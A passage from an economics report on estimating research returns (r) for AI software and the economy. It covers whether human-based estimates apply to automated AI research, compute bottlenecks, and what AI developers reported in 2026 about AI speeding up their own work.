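Ho and Whitfill's version assumes slightly faster growth of computing and gives effort growth of 1.15, which Tadepalli uses as the upper end of the range. Tadepalli keeps staff growth as the central value because the model does not include experiments. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. This is a good reason to count computing when estimating r from past data.

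The spending shares are uncertain, especially for the computing that runs AI systems as research assistants. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. If computing for AI research assistants made up 5% of research spending and grew tenfold a year, effort growth would rise from 1.08 to 1.14, and r would fall to about 0.80.

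Companies could also calculate the growth of research effort by subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of research spending. This would require a special price index, because wages do not fall as computing prices do.

The next table combines the range of efficiency estimates with the two measures of effort.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Log points | r, counting staff | r, counting staff and computing |
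|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold (gains that do not depend on scale) | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 1.5-fold (small scale) | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli's average) | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.85 |
| 3-fold (main stage of training) | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.01 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.16 |
| 10-fold (all stages, highest estimate) | 2.30 | 2.68 | 2.13 |

Counting computing as well as staff lowers every value by about a fifth, whereas the choice of efficiency estimate can change r by a factor of more than 20. Cunningham and colleagues use 3-fold growth for both efficiency and effort in their calibration, so their r is exactly 1. The values in the last column apply when staff and computing grow together, so they would overstate what extra researchers could achieve with computing fixed.

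### Why software values exceed the economy-wide one

Most of the published software values are at least three times the r of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues' TFP data. Part of the difference is probably real, because modern AI is a young field and its researchers have found large efficiency gains of a kind that older industries may have exhausted long ago.

The choice of field also affects the estimate of r, since economists chose AI because its software has improved quickly. Forethought describes a study of algorithms for many kinds of problem, which found almost no efficiency gains over several decades for close to half of them. An average over all research includes such fields, as well as industries like farming and construction, where progress is much slower.

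As with transistors, the effort series also leave out useful work in other fields. Chip designers made larger experiments possible, and mathematicians and computer scientists supplied many of the methods.

The units also differ. A program that needs half as much computing is rarely worth twice as much to its users, so r would be lower if A measured economic value. But savings in computing are the right unit for judging whether a software intelligence explosion is possible, because they determine how many AI researchers can run on the available computers.

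Using a software value for the whole economy would therefore give badly misleading forecasts. With an r of 1.07, doubling all research would eventually double TFP instead of raising it by 25%. That value is also above the economy-wide threshold of 0.67, which would suggest that automating research alone could make growth explode.

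## Judging whether estimates from human researchers apply to AI

Nearly all the estimates of r in the previous sections, including those for AI software, come from data on research done by people. An economist who uses one of these estimates to forecast automated research assumes that AI systems and people add to a single quantity of research effort, and that φ and λ are the same whichever supplies it.

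Cunningham and colleagues explicitly make this assumption. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing for experiments into one measure of effort so they can use data on people to predict the effect of AI. Tadepalli rejects a single measure because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

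### Whether AI would face the same φ

Research productivity can fall because the remaining ideas are harder to find or because researchers become less able to find them. If people found the easiest ideas first, AI systems will have to search among the same harder ones, and a φ estimated from human research applies to AI too. Kortum's search model fits the first explanation, because the chance of beating the best existing technique depends only on how good that technique is.

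Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, proposed a different cause in 2009. He argued that as knowledge accumulates, each person can master a smaller share of it. According to the summary of his theory in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026), this "burden of knowledge" leads to longer training, narrower expertise and more teamwork.

AI might avoid part of the burden of knowledge. A company trains a model once and can then run many copies, each with some knowledge of almost every field. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) suggests that this breadth could overcome limits on human creativity, and cites GNoME, an AI system that identifies possible new materials. Part of the burden would remain, because a model also has to learn new knowledge, and its developer pays for the extra training.

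The effect on r depends on how much of β comes from the burden:

1. Suppose the burden reduces each researcher's effective effort in proportion to A^(−b). With N researchers, effective effort is N·A^(−b).
2. Let β_ideas be the part of β that comes from the ideas themselves. The growth rate of technology is then θ·A^(−β_ideas − λb)·N^λ.
3. An economist who counts researchers therefore estimates β = β_ideas + λ·b.
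4. For an AI system that carries none of the burden, r is λ/β_ideas.

The table applies this to the r of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues' data.

| Share of β due to the burden of knowledge | r for AI without the burden |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
| A quarter | 0.43 |
| Half | 0.64 |
| Three-quarters | 1.28 |

The burden of knowledge would have to account for just over half of β to raise r above 0.67, the threshold for explosive growth from automating research alone. Its true share cannot be estimated from aggregate data, because both causes of β strengthen as technology advances. Falling average talent is another human cause that would not apply to identical AI copies, but the correction for it belongs in the effort series.

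Escaping the burden would also bring a one-time gain. If the burden accounts for half of β and λ is 1, it cut each researcher's productivity to about a quarter while American TFP rose 2.5-fold, and AI could recover that loss at once.

AI could also have a lower φ than people. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) argue in *AI in Science* that current systems are strongest where they can learn from large amounts of data, and that human judgment matters most where data are sparse. If a growing share of the remaining ideas lies in areas with sparse data, AI's productivity could fall faster than human researchers'.

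### More copies and faster copies

A thousand copies of one model have had the same training, so they may try the same approach to a problem. That would make λ lower for AI than for a thousand people with different backgrounds. But a company can divide the possible approaches among its copies and give each one a record of every failed attempt, whereas rival human laboratories rarely share that much.

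The available evidence concerns people who use AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study by Hao and colleagues of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. In contrast, Hill and Stein found that after the release of AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, basic research increased on proteins whose structure had been unknown, relative to those whose structure was already known. These results show that AI can concentrate research or spread it out, but they do not provide a λ for AI researchers.

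If λ differs between AI and people, r does too, even if ideas are equally hard for both to find. Suppose r is 0.32 for people and λ is 0.5 for AI. If λ is 1 for people, β is about 3.1 and r for AI is 0.16. If λ is also 0.5 for people, β is about 1.6 and r for AI is 0.32. American data are not enough to determine which case applies, because they contain so little information about λ by itself.

Speeding up research also has a different effect from adding researchers. If every step of research ran ten times as fast, a year of progress would take about five weeks, so the flow of ideas would be ten times as large whatever the value of λ. Ten times as many researchers at the old speed would multiply the flow by 10^λ, or 3.2 if λ is 0.5. With that λ and an r of 0.32, the long-run level of technology would be 4.4 times as high with faster research and 2.1 times as high with more researchers. A forecast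 that treats a tenfold speed-up as ten times as many researchers would therefore understate the effect of the speed-up.

However, the full gain requires experiments to run ten times as fast too. Faster reasoning doesn't make cells grow faster or patients respond to a drug sooner.

### When researchers multiply but experiments do not

In past data, research equipment grew along with the number of researchers. Automation could multiply the number of researchers without adding equipment. How much that helps depends on ε, here the elasticity of substitution between researchers and other research inputs. Economists call the inputs complements if ε is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

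Suppose two-thirds of research spending initially goes to computing for experiments and the other third to researchers. The number of researchers then rises a hundredfold while the amount of computing stays the same.

| ε | Resulting research effort |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 4.6 times |
| 2.58 | 20 times |

The highest value of ε in the table comes from Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the main attempt to estimate this elasticity for AI research. Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages, computing and computing prices at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimises its costs buys more computing per employee when computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, and the strength of that response is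 an estimate of ε.

Their two versions of the calculation give opposite results. When they measured computing directly, ε was 2.58, which makes computing and researchers good substitutes. When they instead measured it by the number of experiments it could support at the scale of the leading models, which required more computing as models grew, ε was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but with a standard error of 0.30 the estimate is compatible with zero, which would mean that research needs computing and researchers in fixed proportions.

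Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second version. They argue that if the first were correctly specified, adding training computing as a control should not have changed the estimate, although they accept that this reasoning is not conclusive. The second version relies on a ratio of research computing to training computing that they had for only one company in one year and applied to every company and year. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, so they cannot tell from the data whether companies changed it when prices changed. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

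The disagreement matters greatly for a software intelligence explosion. If ε is above 1, extra copies can make up for a fixed supply of computing, and whether an explosion occurs depends, as usual, on whether r exceeds 1. If ε is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling no matter how many copies run. Progress could then keep accelerating only if φ were above 1, but in that case even a constant number of human researchers would have produced an explosion.

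Other fields need laboratories and physical tests as well as computers. Benjamin Jones cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, with a median ε between research tasks of about 0.5. Those estimates come from differences between the people in research teams, so applying them to AI also means extrapolating from human data.

Jones works through several extreme cases with ε at 0.5 and a fixed research budget. Equipment and other non-labour inputs initially account for a third of research spending, and machines become infinitely productive at every task they perform.

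| Share of current human tasks that machines take over | Initial rise in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

If AI can do only half of the existing non-labour tasks, and equipment such as telescopes and particle accelerators does the rest, the first figure falls from 2.25 to 1.44. These are also only the initial gains, and if φ is below 1, the growth rate falls again as technology advances.

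The potential gain therefore differs between fields. Jones expects enormous gains where reasoning is nearly all of the work, as in pure mathematics and software design, but perhaps only modest ones in drug development or particle physics. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight to test. Designing it instantly would cut the total from ten years to eight, so drugs would arrive only 1.25 times as fast.

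### Weak links in the whole economy

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti extend this reasoning to the production of both goods and ideas. They call tasks "weak links" when strong performance in some cannot make up for poor performance in others. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

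In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, ε, at 0.3. They take λ = 1 and φ = −2 from Bloom and colleagues, which implies r = 1/3, and keep these values as machines take over research. Their forecasts therefore depend on the assumption that estimates from human researchers also apply to AI.

They simulate two main futures:

- In the first, machines keep improving relative to workers at the pace of American private business since 1950, which they estimate at 3.6 percentage points a year. Economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth.
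- In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060.

Both simulations use the same φ and λ, so the difference between them comes from how fast machines improve and take over tasks. A better estimate of r would not show which future is more likely.

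Jones and Tonetti call their figures preliminary. They obtained one important input, the rate at which businesses automated tasks in the past, by asking ChatGPT's research tool. If the true rate were half as high, their estimate of how much faster machines improved than workers in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Their simulations are therefore more useful for showing how weak links delay growth than for predicting when growth will accelerate.

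### Beyond the range of past data

American research effort grew 4.3% a year in Bloom and colleagues' data, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes 107 years. Trammell and Korinek calculate that AI could raise total research effort 65-fold in about five years.

Constant values of φ and λ may describe the past well and still fail after such a jump. Suppose effective research effort has a ceiling and equals I/(1 + I/100), where I is 1 in the 2000s. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effective effort would have risen 22.8-fold instead of 23-fold, a difference too small to detect in the data. But from the 2000s level, a hundredfold rise in I would raise effective effort only 50-fold, and a thousandfold rise only 92-fold.

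The speed at which research effort grows also matters. Past effort grew slowly enough for universities to train staff and for firms to build laboratories. If effort multiplies within a few years, the result will depend on λ and on the supply of other inputs, and the historical estimate of r is little help in predicting either.

### Measuring AI's contribution directly

A more direct approach is to measure how much AI already adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In their model, AI progress can keep accelerating without more staff or computing if

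r × (rise in research effort per index point) × (rise in the index from better algorithms) > 1

They set r at 1. They estimate from the relationship between training compute and index scores that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the index by 0.065 points, so each extra point takes roughly 15% better algorithms. With r at 1, that improvement eventually requires 15% more research effort. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if one more index point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

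The estimate of the actual gain comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Capability had risen by 16 index points since February 2025, when the benefit of AI for engineering was still unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only people's work, not total research output. If labour accounts for a third of research inputs and ε is 1, making people four times as productive raises research effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point. The survey and the 16-point gain also refer to different Claude models, which is another source of error.

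An average can also understate the latest gain. If the gain per point rose steadily from zero and averaged 9%, the latest point would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain is rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold still depends on an r estimated from human research. The next table uses values from the estimates for AI software.

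| r for AI software | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 18% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 1.26 | 12% |
| 1.89 | 8% |

With the highest of these values, which comes from language models, a gain of 9% would already be enough.

A second method gives a much smaller effect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest treating a more capable model as equivalent to extra copies of a weaker one. Estimates from 2023 imply that one index point is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more copies. Multiplying that by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers gives the gain in total effort. If the share were 5%, each point would add about 1% to total effort. Even with the 30% estimate, the share would have to be at least half to reach the 15% threshold.

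AI companies have not published this share. The method also assumes that companies already spend the right amount on AI researchers, which is doubtful when models and working methods change within months. The gap between 1% and 9% is a good reason to ask companies for controlled tests of what better models add to research.

### What AI developers reported in 2026

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress.

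*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that at the end of November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop its successors, a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. The company had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people.

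The two statements are compatible. When β is positive, steady progress requires growing research effort. AI could supply much of that growth, and so be a major factor in the latest models, without speeding up progress. Frequent releases are also weak evidence of acceleration, because a company can release more models without improving its algorithms faster.

### Why new theorems do not measure TFP

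AI can contribute ideas and judgment to research, in addition to routine work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto in which AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly relative to human ones. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions about AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

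Even a major theorem found by AI cannot be used to estimate r for the economy, because TFP rises only when people use an idea to produce more from the same capital and labour. In theoretical computer science, for instance, a new algorithm may be faster than existing methods only on extremely large problems, and slower at the sizes firms need.

Theoretical computer science is also unusually favourable for AI because it needs no laboratory and computers can check many proofs automatically. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress in tasks that are easy to verify, including mathematics and software, and warn that messier fields could lag behind. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

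Counts of theorems also don't include the amount of AI effort behind both successful and failed attempts, or a way to compare the value of the results, and an estimate of r needs both.

### A checklist for forecasts

Anyone using a human-based r to forecast the effects of AI research should take the following steps:

1. Define a unit of AI research effort, and explain how a faster or more capable model converts into extra units.
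2. Estimate how much of β comes from human limits such as the burden of knowledge. If the answer is unknown, repeat the forecast with shares of zero and one half.
3. Vary λ while holding β fixed. Holding r fixed instead would hide the effect of duplication among AI systems.
4. List the inputs that AI does not supply, such as computing, laboratories and clinical trials, and forecast their growth separately. Try values of ε both below and above 1.
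5. Compare the forecast rise in effort with the range of the data behind r. If effort jumps, report the first decade separately from the long run.
6. For AI software, check that both efficiency and capability improve fast enough, because Tadepalli's model requires both for an explosion.
7. Compare the forecast with direct measurements of AI's effect on research, and subtract the effect of growth in staff and computing.
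8. Use an r that describes the output being forecast. An r for software efficiency or patents cannot forecast TFP.
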